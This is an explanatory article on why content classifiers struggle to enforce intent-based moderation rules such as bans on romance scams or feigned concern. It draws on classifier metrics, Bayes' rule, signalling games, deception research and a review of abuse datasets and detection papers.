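# Why content classifiers struggle to detect harms that depend on intent

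## What intent-based rules ask and what a content classifier sees

A content classifier is a program that reads a piece of content, such as a post, a comment or a private message, and outputs a category or a score for how likely the content is to break a rule. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run chatbots all use classifiers because people write far more than human moderators can read. Many of the rules forbid acting with a certain purpose, such as deceiving someone, promoting a product in disguise or asking questions in bad faith. Classifiers have a poor record on these rules. People offer three explanations, which they often fail to separate even though each would call for a different remedy. The first is that nobody can tell intent from a text, the second is that developers never trained existing classifiers to look for it, and the third is that platforms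 detect many violations but choose not to act on them.

A new acquaintance might send this private message: "Hi! I loved your photos from Lisbon. I just moved here and hardly know anyone. How is your week going?" Someone running a romance-baiting scam, a fraud that builds affection over weeks of chat before steering the victim into a fake investment, might send it too. To tell the two apart, a moderator would want to know whether the account's name and photographs belong to the sender, whether the sender really did just move, how many strangers received the same text that morning, and what the sender asked of earlier contacts after befriending them. The message contains none of this information. Meta's fraud policy, *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices*, defines romance fraud as a fraudulent attempt to start a relationship while offering or asking for money. This message doesn't mention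 money, though a scammer might bring it up weeks later.

### Rules about wording, effects and intent

Some rules concern wording. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page for advertisers bars slurs "in any context", including those where the company allows them in ordinary posts. A moderator can apply that rule with the advert and a list of slurs, and a program can more or less do the same.

Other rules concern effects. On 18 May 2026 TikTok removed a video in 29 European countries as misinformation. In its *Statement of reason details* (2026), filed in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, TikTok explained that it bans false information that may lead to violence or "cause public panic", "no matter the intent of the person posting it". Software both detected the video and decided to remove it. Applying such a rule well is hard because it requires knowing whether a claim is false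 and how people are likely to react to it, but it does not require knowing the poster's state of mind.

Whether someone breaks an intent-based rule depends on what they were trying to do. Meta, for example, prohibits content that "purposefully employs deceptive means" to defraud people or to drive engagement. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) treats intent as a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and values, which other people can only infer from evidence. The law has long relied on such inferences, taking a signature as evidence that someone meant to enter a contract. Moderators have to make the same kind of inference, usually with much less evidence.

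Actual policies mix the three. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for ordinary posts permits a slur that the speaker repeats to condemn it, provided that intention is clear, so a rule about wording also depends on intent.

### Performative and fraudulent behaviour

Fraudulent behaviour means deceiving someone to gain money, information or access. Performative behaviour is speech that shows an audience a belief, concern or purpose the speaker does not hold. A commenter may feign concern, writing "I only worry that this campaign will hurt the people it wants to help" while hoping that the campaign fails. Someone may ask one courteous question after another with no interest in the answers, to wear the other side down. Disguised promotion is also performative, such as a glowing review that doesn't disclose that the manufacturer paid for it. So is ironic hostility, in which the speaker presents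 real contempt as a joke so they can disown it later.

The two categories overlap, since a scammer who writes the Lisbon message is pretending to be friendly. They differ in the evidence they tend to leave. A successful fraud ends in a payment or a stolen password, and the victim may report it. Disguised promotion may leave a contract or an invoice. A bad-faith question often leaves nothing that would later establish what the asker wanted.

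J. L. Austin's "performative utterance" is a different idea, an utterance that carries out the act it names, as "I promise" does. Satire is a performance in the sense used here, but the audience is meant to see through it, and it usually breaks no rule.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Developers build most abuse classifiers through supervised classification, according to *Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms* (Nakov, Nayak and colleagues, 2021). They begin by collecting examples, and the collections vary enormously in size. The paper cites an earlier count of 64 abusive-language datasets, about half of which had fewer than 5,000 items. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw used 38 million records to train Perspective API, its free service for scoring comments, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

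People then label the examples. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw showed most comments in one public data set to between 3 and 10 raters. A model could then learn to predict the share of raters who called a comment toxic. Wang and colleagues point out that this step reduces whatever a rater concludes about the author's intent to a simple label such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The procedure also assumes that the rater had enough context to judge.

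Next, in training, the program predicts a label for each example, compares it with the human label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its error. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier made this way "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the rule from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the rest. If rude words separate the flagged examples from the others well, the program will come to rely on rude words, whatever the policy's writers intended.

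The finished classifier gives each new piece of content a score, usually between 0 and 1, but researchers disagree about what the score means. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, interpret a Perspective score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. That fits the way Jigsaw set up its labels. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. In their view, a score doesn't correspond to agreement among raters or to how severe or common the harm is. It is safer to treat a higher score as a sign that the text looks more toxic, without attaching a fixed meaning to the number.

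Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the platform acts. Researchers who used Perspective mostly chose their own threshold for each study and often did not report it. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a Perspective plugin with fairly high default thresholds that each forum's administrators can change. Discourse warns in its documentation that friendly swearing can cross the threshold more easily on the standard model. Finally, the platform deletes the post, hides it, or puts it in a queue for a person to review. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests milder uses, such as giving feedback to commenters or letting readers filter what they see.

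For most of the past decade, developers gave classifiers only the surface wording of a message, meaning its words, tone and phrasing, without who sent it or why. Perspective takes a sentence or short passage without the sender, the target or the surrounding conversation, and it scores only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The same words get the same score wherever they appear, so a classifier can flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found that ToxicBERT, an openly available toxicity classifier, flags a threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes as toxic and threatening, although most readers would take it as a grumble between housemates. The Lisbon message contains nothing rude, and it gets the same score whether a newcomer or a scammer typed it.

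### Toxicity scorers, guard models and models with a written rule

Studies of intent test several kinds of classifier, and a failure means something different for each.

A toxicity scorer such as Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Perspective API also scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but none of the attributes it lists concerns deception. A toxicity scorer that passes the Lisbon message is therefore working as designed, and a platform that relies on one to catch scams has chosen the wrong tool. Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day. Perspective's scores will remain in the research record for a long time, since Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study them.

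Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or harmful, mainly to supervise chatbots. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks both prompts and replies, according to *PolicyMem* (2026), a paper on enforcing written policies. Many guard models come with a fixed list of harms, so they have no label for a kind of manipulation that isn't on the list. *GSPR* (2025), which compares several of these models, counts 14 built-in policies in Llama Guard 3 and 6 risk categories in Google's ShieldGemma.

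A language model can also take a written rule together with a piece of content and judge whether the content breaks the rule. General-purpose models can do this, and some developers now tune models for the task. One such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, returns its reasoning along with its decision. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes several more that accept a policy at the time of use, including DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard. Changing the rule then means editing a document, whereas a traditional classifier would need retraining.

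Developers can write an intent-based rule for such a model. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) defines deceptive spam by its "hidden or fraudulent intent". But the policy's example of phishing, a notice that the reader's account is locked with an instruction to enter a password, can be recognized mostly from its wording. The wording of the Lisbon message doesn't reveal its intent in this way. gpt-oss-safeguard can read a whole chat, which provides more evidence than a single sentence, but it has no information about the account or its other conversations unless the developer supplies it.

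OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends what they flag to a slower reasoning model. If a platform used this arrangement for fraud and its fast classifier looked for suspicious phrasing, a polite opening message would never reach the model that applies the rule.

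### How researchers score a classifier

The usual measures of a classifier's performance all come from one small table. In an invented example, a classifier processes 10,000 private messages, including 100 from scammers.

| | From a scammer | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,800 | 9,820 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real violations, here 80 out of 180, or 44%. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. F1 combines the two into a single score from 0 to 1 by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.57 here. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 100 out of 9,900, or about 1%.

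Plain accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. This classifier is right 98.8% of the time, and a program that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time. Kappa corrects for this sort of thing. It measures agreement between two judges after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we treat the classifier and the true answers as two judges, they agree on 98.8% of messages. Two judges who flagged 1.8% and 1% of messages at random would agree about 97.2% of the time, so kappa is about 0.57. Xu and colleagues follow the common convention of calling 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human labellers, where a low value suggests that the labels themselves may be unreliable.

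Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, the same as a classifier with precision and recall both at one third. Incivility is largely a matter of tone, so it ought to be easier for a toxicity scorer to detect than deception.

Precision also depends on how common violations are in the test set. If half of the 10,000 messages came from scammers, the same recall and false positive rate would give 4,000 correct flags and about 50 false ones, a precision of 99% instead of 44%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where scams are rare.

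All of these measures assume that somebody knows which messages came from scammers. The answer a classifier is scored against is called the ground truth, and for a slur it is fairly easy to establish. For intent, it may be a reader's judgement, the author's own statement, or a role that an experimenter assigned, and these can disagree about the same message. If the ground truth is readers' judgements, a classifier that matches all of them, including the mistaken ones, will get a perfect score.

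## The theoretical argument: the same words can serve opposite purposes

The ground truth for intent is hard to establish partly because people with opposite aims can write the same message. Philosophers of language, probability theorists and economists have each worked out part of the argument that nobody can tell intent from a text. Together, their work supports that claim only for single messages from people who copy honest speech well.

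### What a sentence means and what a speaker wants

A symptom and a sentence can both "mean" something, but in different ways. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) points out that someone who says a patient's spots meant measles cannot then say that the patient didn't have measles, but someone who says that three rings on the bell mean the bus is full can add that the conductor made a mistake and the bus isn't full. The words of a message have meaning in the same way as the bell, so "I just moved here" means that the sender has just moved even when the sender is lying.

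A speaker can also mean something different from the literal meaning of the sentence. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is requesting the salt, although the sentence is literally a question about ability. In Grice's rough definition, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Listeners normally presume that a speaker means what people usually mean by the words, and turn to the context when they are in doubt. In Grice's example, people who hear someone shout "pump" at a fire don't fetch a bicycle pump. A classifier that receives only the word "pump" lacks the context needed to tell which kind is meant.

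Irony is a problem of this kind. A commenter who writes "what a charming family" may mean the opposite, and a reader who knows the commenter and the thread can often tell. Fraud is different because the scammer usually wants the victim to take the words in their ordinary sense. Grice excluded ulterior aims from meaning. If a speaker tells someone something to get them to act, only the attempt to inform them counts towards what the speaker meant. The newcomer and the scammer who send the Lisbon message therefore mean the same thing by it: they have just moved, know few people and would like a reply. A reader could understand the message perfectly and still not know which of them wrote it.

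Grice's example of a hidden aim is a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The trick fails if the detective recognises the man's aim. A scammer who plans to bring up an investment in three weeks must hide that plan for the same reason. A program that understood language better should therefore do better on irony, but it might do no better on the opening message of a fraud.

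The purpose that matters may belong to someone other than the writer. A post may have a creator, a poster and several sharers, each with a different state of mind, as Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, the earlier version of their paper on moderation. One person can share a hateful post to recruit supporters, and another can share the same post unchanged as a warning.

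### How imitation destroys evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a message should change a moderator's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the sender is a scammer before the moderator reads the message, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a scammer is to send the message than an honest sender is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) concludes that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So even if scammers often write friendly messages, a friendly message is evidence of a scam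 only if scammers are more likely than honest senders to write one.

Suppose that 6% of scammers' first messages contain the word "kindly", compared with 0.5% of honest people's. The likelihood ratio is 12, so seeing the word multiplies the odds of a scam by 12. Scammers then learn that the word gives them away, and they cut back until it appears in 0.5% of their first messages too. The ratio falls to 1, so seeing the word no longer affects the odds of a scam, even though its meaning and how often honest people use it haven't changed.

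Scammers can do the same with spelling, warmth, length or any other feature of the text. If they matched honest senders in every respect, so that each possible message was equally probable from either group, the ratio would be 1 for every message and for any score computed from it. A classifier would then flag the same share of scams as of honest messages at any threshold, and more training data or a larger model would not change this.

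When only some scammers imitate honest messages, the limit on detection applies only to them. Suppose half of all scammers copy honest messages perfectly and the rest write so clumsily that a classifier catches every one. If the classifier's false positive rate is 1%, its recall is 50.5%, because it catches all of the clumsy half and 1% of the imitators.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Whether scammers will imitate honest people depends on what they stand to gain and lose by it. Economists study this with signalling games, in which an informed sender chooses a message and an uninformed receiver decides how to respond. They look for an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which all types of sender send the same signal. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals,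 so the receiver can tell them apart.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine Sally applying to a company that has one job for high-ability workers and another for low-ability workers. In their first example, Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, so she has no reason to lie about her ability and the company can believe her. In their second, the high-ability job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

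The Lisbon message resembles the second example, since the newcomer and the scammer both want the reader to trust them and write back. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general result that if the sender always prefers the same one of the receiver's two possible responses, no equilibrium is informative. A scammer can be courteous as easily as anyone else, so courtesy can't distinguish the scammer from the newcomer.

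But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey something when the sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, though only in vague terms. The formula in Wolitzky's slides can be applied to the sale of a used bicycle. Suppose the bicycle's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller would like the buyer to think it 0.1 better than it is. Buyers can't trust an exact figure, because every seller would inflate it, but they can trust a seller who says only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. A buyer who hears "below" will guess 0.15, and one who hears "above" will guess 0.65. A seller whose bicycle is exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so this seller gains nothing by lying. Sellers with worse bicycles prefer the lower guess, and sellers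 with better ones prefer the higher. If sellers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, buyers couldn't trust even this rough message.

The less two people's interests conflict, the more they can learn from each other's unsupported claims. Members of a gardening forum who want the same advice to spread can mostly take each other at their word, but a reader dealing with a fraudster can learn much less from what the fraudster says.

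A signal can separate people whose interests do conflict if it costs some of them more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with an example about education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, the less productive workers would have to spend more than 1 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers do, because they spend less than 1 for the same gain. The employer can then infer productivity from education, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in the example. If both groups had the same costs, they would make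 the same choice and education would reveal nothing about productivity.

An identity check could work in this way. It takes an honest user a few minutes, but a scammer who gives a real name gives the police a lead, and one who uses false papers may have to buy new ones after every ban. A long honest record is hard to fake because a scammer has to put off the fraud for years, whereas an honest user builds the record in the course of ordinary life. Both examples apply Spence's model, and whether they hold on a given platform depends on prices. If scammers can cheaply buy or steal old accounts, an account's age no longer distinguishes them from honest users.

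Verification also makes some lies hard to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Name verification comes close to this, since a user may decline to give a name but can't easily give a false one.

Costly signals have drawbacks. Spence found that everyone, including the more productive workers, could end up worse off than if nobody had signalled. Identity checks likewise burden honest users, and someone with good reason to stay anonymous may look like a scammer. Spence also noted that a signal can be informative for some jobs and not for others. Requiring a verified name may deter a fraudster who fears arrest, but it will do much less to deter a commenter who feigns concern and risks nothing by using their own name.

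### The base rate

Even a classifier that picks up real differences between scammers and honest users can flag mostly honest users when scammers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 999,000 honest ones, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 900 of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 9,990 honest ones. Its precision is about 8%, because only 900 of the 10,890 accounts it flags are fraudulent.

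Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single account. The base rate, meaning how common violations are, sets the prior odds at 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 999, or a probability of about 8%.

Suppose the platform wants to be 95% sure before it bans anyone, a threshold that Meta has reportedly used for advertisers it suspects of fraud. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To raise the odds from 1 to 999 to that level, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or about 19,000. A classifier that kept its 90% recall could wrongly flag at most about 47 of the 999,000 honest accounts.

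| Evidence about one account | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly copied honest message | 1 | 0.1% |
| The word "kindly", before scammers dropped it | 12 | 1.2% |
| One flag from the classifier | 90 | 8.3% |
| Two independent flags of the same quality | 8,100 | 89% |
| Enough for a 95% threshold | about 19,000 | 95% |

Two flags do much better than one because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition and makes strengths of evidence easier to compare. A few moderately suspicious facts can add up to a strong case. But a perfectly copied message has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so even a thousand such messages add nothing. Running the same classifier on two similar messages from one person also doesn't produce two independent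 flags, because whatever caused an error on the first will probably cause one on the second.

### Imperfect imitators

Real people don't imitate as well as the theory allows. Farrell and Rabin concede in *Cheap Talk* that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments on Sobel and Crawford's model. As predicted, senders conveyed less when their interests differed more from the receivers', but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory implied.

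This is good evidence against assuming a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, but it may not apply to professional fraud. Professional scammers have practice and a strong motive, and they can paste in messages that honest people wrote. The theory probably fits them better than it fits laboratory volunteers.

A scam eventually has to depart from honest conversation, because the scammer must ask for a payment, a password or a move to an investment site. Honest new acquaintances ask for these much less often, so the whole conversation can be strong evidence of a scam even if the first twenty messages provide none. Detection may still come late, and if the scammer moves the chat to another app before asking, the request never appears on the first platform.

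Performative behaviour doesn't have to reach such a point. A commenter who feigns concern about a campaign succeeds if other readers become discouraged, and can stay courteous indefinitely. The imitation argument therefore applies more strongly to bad-faith comments than to fraud, even though fraud does more obvious damage.

### How people and courts infer intent

People judge one another's intentions every day, but they do it poorly when they have only the speaker's behaviour to go on. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reviews the research. Across laboratory studies, observers who judged truthfulness from behaviour, such as fidgeting, pauses or the amount of detail in a story, were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues, observers with only behaviour to go on were right 57% of the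 time, and those who also had information about the context were right 75% of the time.

Bond and colleagues separated the two sources more cleanly in an experiment. Observers who could only watch the speakers scored 51%. Those who also knew what incentives each speaker had to lie or tell the truth scored 76%. A third group, which knew the incentives but never saw the speakers, scored 97%. Watching the speakers seems to have distracted people from better evidence.

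If observers were equally likely to misjudge a truth and a lie, an accuracy of 54% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, 75% to a ratio of 3, and 97% to a ratio of about 32. On the invented platform, where 1 account in 1,000 is fraudulent, an accused account would have only a 3% chance of being fraudulent even with a ratio of 32.

Outside the laboratory, people mostly catch lies through evidence other than the liar's behaviour. Sánchez and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four studies that asked people how they had discovered a lie. About 82% of the indicators they gave were things like a witness, a physical trace or a confession, and 17% were the liar's behaviour. One later study did not find this pattern. People can also report only the lies they discovered, and lies that leave evidence such as a photograph are easier to discover, so the 82% may overstate how much such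 evidence helps with lies in general.

What a person says can still be useful if it can be compared with other information. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore a friendly or confident manner, investigate first, and check the details of what people tell them. "I just moved here" is weak evidence of deception by itself, but it becomes much stronger if the account has logged in from the same city for six years.

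Courts work in a similar way. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a set of model jury instructions from a US federal appeals court, tells jurors that "one cannot read another person's mind". They may infer intent by weighing the defendant's words alongside what the defendant did and failed to do, and the surrounding circumstances. They may also conclude, though they don't have to, that the defendant intended the natural and probable consequences of an act. A jury also hears about a defendant whom investigators have already singled out, so it doesn't start from odds of 1 to 999.

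The theory limits what anyone can infer from the text of a single well-copied message, but it leaves open how much they can infer from the sender's conduct. A platform that carries the Lisbon message also knows how many strangers received it. Suppose 30% of fraudulent accounts send the same text to more than a hundred strangers in a morning, but only 1 in 50,000 honest accounts does. The likelihood ratio is then 15,000, so observing this behavior raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to almost 94% without anyone reading the message. If the message also contained a phrase 1.3 times as common among scammers as among honest users, the probability would rise above 95%.

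## What the rules, the training labels and the research papers record

A sender's conduct can reveal far more about intent than one skillfully copied message, but researchers have seldom given that evidence to classifiers or to the people who label training data. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, by Wang and colleagues, reports how seldom. It compares platform policies with 42 papers that present datasets of online abuse and 168 that present ways to detect it. Its counts are relevant mainly to the claim that developers never trained classifiers to look for intent.

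### What platform policies ask

The review argues that, under most platform policies, whether content is abusive depends on someone's state of mind. It quotes policies as of May 2024, some of which fit that description better than others.

Twitter, now X, defined violent entities as those that "deliberately target humans or essential infrastructure" to further a cause, and hateful entities as those that have "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Both definitions were still in X's *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023) in July 2026. But they describe organisations, so X can study a group's record once and apply the result to every post that promotes the group, without a moderator having to work out the group's intentions each time.

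Instagram let users share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness of it, if they made their intent clear. In *Hard Questions* (2017), its parent company Facebook, now Meta, had acknowledged that sometimes the words are ambiguous and "the intent behind them is unknown". In December 2024, Meta still required people "to clearly indicate their intent". The current rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads requires only that the intention be clear, which the context might show without a statement from the speaker. Both versions say that Meta may remove content when the intention is unclear. Moderators therefore don't have to guess, but someone who quotes a slur to condemn it may have the post removed.

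The review also presents TikTok's definition of hate speech as dependent on intent. That definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over attributes such as race, so an actual attack broke the rule whatever its author wanted. A TikTok safety page online in June 2024 describes hate speech as speech and behaviour that "attack, threaten, dehumanise or degrade" people. A later summary of TikTok's rules, archived by ConductAtlas, bans content that "promotes hate or attacks people". Both describe what the content does. The wording may have changed again, because TikTok announced new guidelines for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

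### What researchers told their annotators

For each dataset, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) recorded whether the instructions to annotators mentioned intent and whether annotators saw any context. Context could be the surrounding conversation or metadata, such as the author's profile or an attached image. Their *Summary of datasets appendix* lists the answers for all 42 datasets, and the totals are as follows.

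| | Context provided | No context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mentioned | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Intent not mentioned | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 15 | 27 | 42 |

In 12 of the 20 datasets whose instructions mentioned intent, annotators had to judge it from the post alone. Only three research teams mentioned intent, provided context and asked annotators to identify the target of the abuse. Their datasets cover cyberbullying on the question-and-answer site ASKfm, cyberbullying on Twitter and abusive language on Reddit.

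The count of 20 is also generous, because it includes any dataset whose instructions or definitions used a word like "intent" anywhere. Some definitions do depend on intent, such as Kennedy and colleagues' definition of hate speech as "language that intends to attack the dignity of a group of people". Zampieri and colleagues instead told annotators to mark a post as offensive if it contained profanity or a targeted insult. A classifier trained on those labels will therefore respond to swearing.

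Five of the six cyberbullying datasets mention intent, compared with 5 of the 22 that their creators describe simply as hate speech. This may be because common definitions of cyberbullying include intentional harassment, whereas many definitions of hate speech refer only to an attack on a group.

Wang and colleagues based these counts on published descriptions, and they acknowledge that annotators may have received fuller instructions than the papers report. *Inclusion criteria and PRISMA diagram appendix* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) shows that they searched for English-language work on hate speech, abuse, offensive language and cyberbullying. None of the 42 datasets is about fraud or disguised promotion, so the review can't show how researchers label those.

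### How a rule about intent becomes a label

Suppose a platform forbids feigned concern and wants a classifier to enforce the rule. Researchers write a definition, collect comments and show each one to five annotators. One comment reads "I only worry that this campaign will hurt the people it wants to help." The annotators know nothing about its author, so each imagines a likely one. Three picture a sincere supporter and two picture an opponent. If the researchers take a majority vote, the comment enters the dataset as "acceptable", and the classifier learns from that label with no record that two annotators disagreed.

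Suppose ten people post this sentence, and three of them want the campaign to fail. Annotators who see only the sentence have no basis for treating the ten comments differently. If they label all ten acceptable, a classifier that reproduces their labels will score 100% accuracy, even though it is wrong about three of the people. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

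Annotators also need to know which state of mind counts. Wang and colleagues point out that the law distinguishes purpose, where someone wants a result, from knowledge, where someone knows the result is likely and doesn't care. Someone who posts a stranger's address to frighten them acts with purpose, while someone who posts it to win an argument, knowing that others will probably use it to make threats, acts only with knowledge. Two careful annotators could label the second post differently if their instructions refer only to "intent to harm".

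Wang and colleagues propose a checklist for people who build datasets. It covers, among other things, what context annotators receive, whether the definitions match the platform's policy, who the initiators and targets are, and whether there is any identifiable intent. This information would make it clearer what a label means. But even with a better form, annotators would still have to guess the author's intent if they had no further evidence about the author.

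### Three kinds of ground truth

Researchers can score a classifier for intent against a reader's judgement, the author's own statement or a role that an experimenter assigned.

Readers' judgements show how a message comes across, which is what a toxicity scorer is supposed to predict, but they can't establish why the author wrote it, however many readers agree. A mistaken label can sometimes be corrected later, for example when a victim reports that the sender of a friendly message went on to ask for money.

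Authors know their purposes better than any reader, and platforms have begun to ask about them. Meta once removed a comment based on the "two buttons" meme, in which a cartoon character can't decide which of two buttons to press. The commenter had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labeled with a denial of the Armenian genocide, and the other with a claim that the victims were terrorists who deserved it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal, and a majority found that the comment fell under the exception for condemning hatred or raising awareness of it. After the board recommended it in 2021, Meta let users explain in an appeal that a post was satirical or condemned what it showed, according to *Adding context to user appeals*.

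Wang and colleagues would ask people about their intent earlier, by prompting them when they post. They suggest that the answers could be reliable evidence of intent and that the question might make people think before they share. This could work for people who want moderators to understand them, but it would work badly for scammers, who lose nothing by choosing the most innocent answer. Researchers who promise anonymity give people less reason to lie, but some people will refuse to answer, others may not recognise their own motives, and those who admit to bad faith may differ from those who don't.

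An experimenter who assigns some participants to act as scammers and others to act as honest users knows each person's role, but the participants may not behave like the people they represent. A volunteer playing a scammer can't profit from the scam or be arrested for it, and may write a clumsier or more theatrical message than a professional would. A classifier could then do well by detecting unconvincing acting. Assigned roles suit controlled comparisons, such as testing whether a classifier changes its answer when only the purpose changes, but they don't show how often the classifier would be right on a platform.

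### Why context can lower agreement

Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, which can discourage them from providing context. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between inferring an individual's intent accurately and keeping agreement high. Annotators with different backgrounds may interpret the same context differently. But some disagreements arise because annotators have too little context.

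Both effects could appear with the comment "what a charming family". Annotators who see it alone will probably all take it as a compliment. If they also learn that the author has argued with the family before but sometimes jokes with them, some will hear sarcasm and others affection, so agreement will fall. If they then see the author's next comment, "people like that shouldn't be allowed to live here", nearly all will recognise the sarcasm, and agreement will rise again.

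Annotators' agreement was high at first because they all relied on the same surface wording, and they were all wrong. Partial context gave them several facts to weigh, which lowered agreement, and decisive context restored it. A drop in kappa after researchers add context is therefore not enough reason to remove the context. The earlier agreement may have been superficial, or the added facts may be ambiguous, and researchers need other evidence of intent to tell which.

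Annotators also take longer and tire sooner when they have to read context, and reading someone's message history intrudes on that person's privacy. A researcher with a fixed budget may have to choose between many labels based on isolated sentences and far fewer based on whole conversations.

### What detection papers gave their models

The 168 detection papers date from 2013 to early 2024. Wang and colleagues checked whether each one used any of ten kinds of information beyond the standard ways of turning text into numbers. Only 16 papers, or 9.5%, used metadata about users, such as their past activity, location or number of followers. Ten used metadata about the post, such as hashtags and how often people shared it.

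Only two papers used the policy that a classifier might have to enforce. Kumar and colleagues tried putting a community's rules into the prompt of a large language model. Calabrese and colleagues developed a way of writing moderation policies for machines to interpret.

Some of the ten categories of information reveal little about intent. Fourteen papers used linguistic cues such as slurs and threatening words, and others used sentiment or topic, all of which come from the text. A model can combine several of these and still have no information about the sender. Three papers used six of the ten categories, and Wang and colleagues single them out as potentially addressing intent. One of the three reused another's dataset. By contrast, 99 of the 168 papers mainly compared models' performance.

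This is good evidence that academic researchers seldom built abuse classifiers to detect intent, but weaker evidence about companies, which don't have to publish their methods and hold account histories that outside researchers can't see. It also covers only the period before developers released models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which take a written policy as input each time they classify something.

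In a small demonstration, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, to classify several statements as abusive or not, with and without cues about the context. Its answers changed with the cues. They gave the same examples to four older classifiers, which produced inconsistent results and relied heavily on individual words. One of the four comes from a paper on abusive language in Indian languages, so it may have been a poor match for English examples.

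The demonstration shows that a general-purpose language model could use context it was given. Wang and colleagues used only a handful of examples and report no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how often the model did so correctly. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what current models can do. A model that changes its answer after a cue hasn't shown that it can infer intent by itself, because a cue that explains the speaker's purpose gives the model what it would otherwise have to infer. The review's broader conclusion, that the best systems of its time couldn't reliably infer intent from short texts, therefore rests mainly on the theory and on other researchers' tests.

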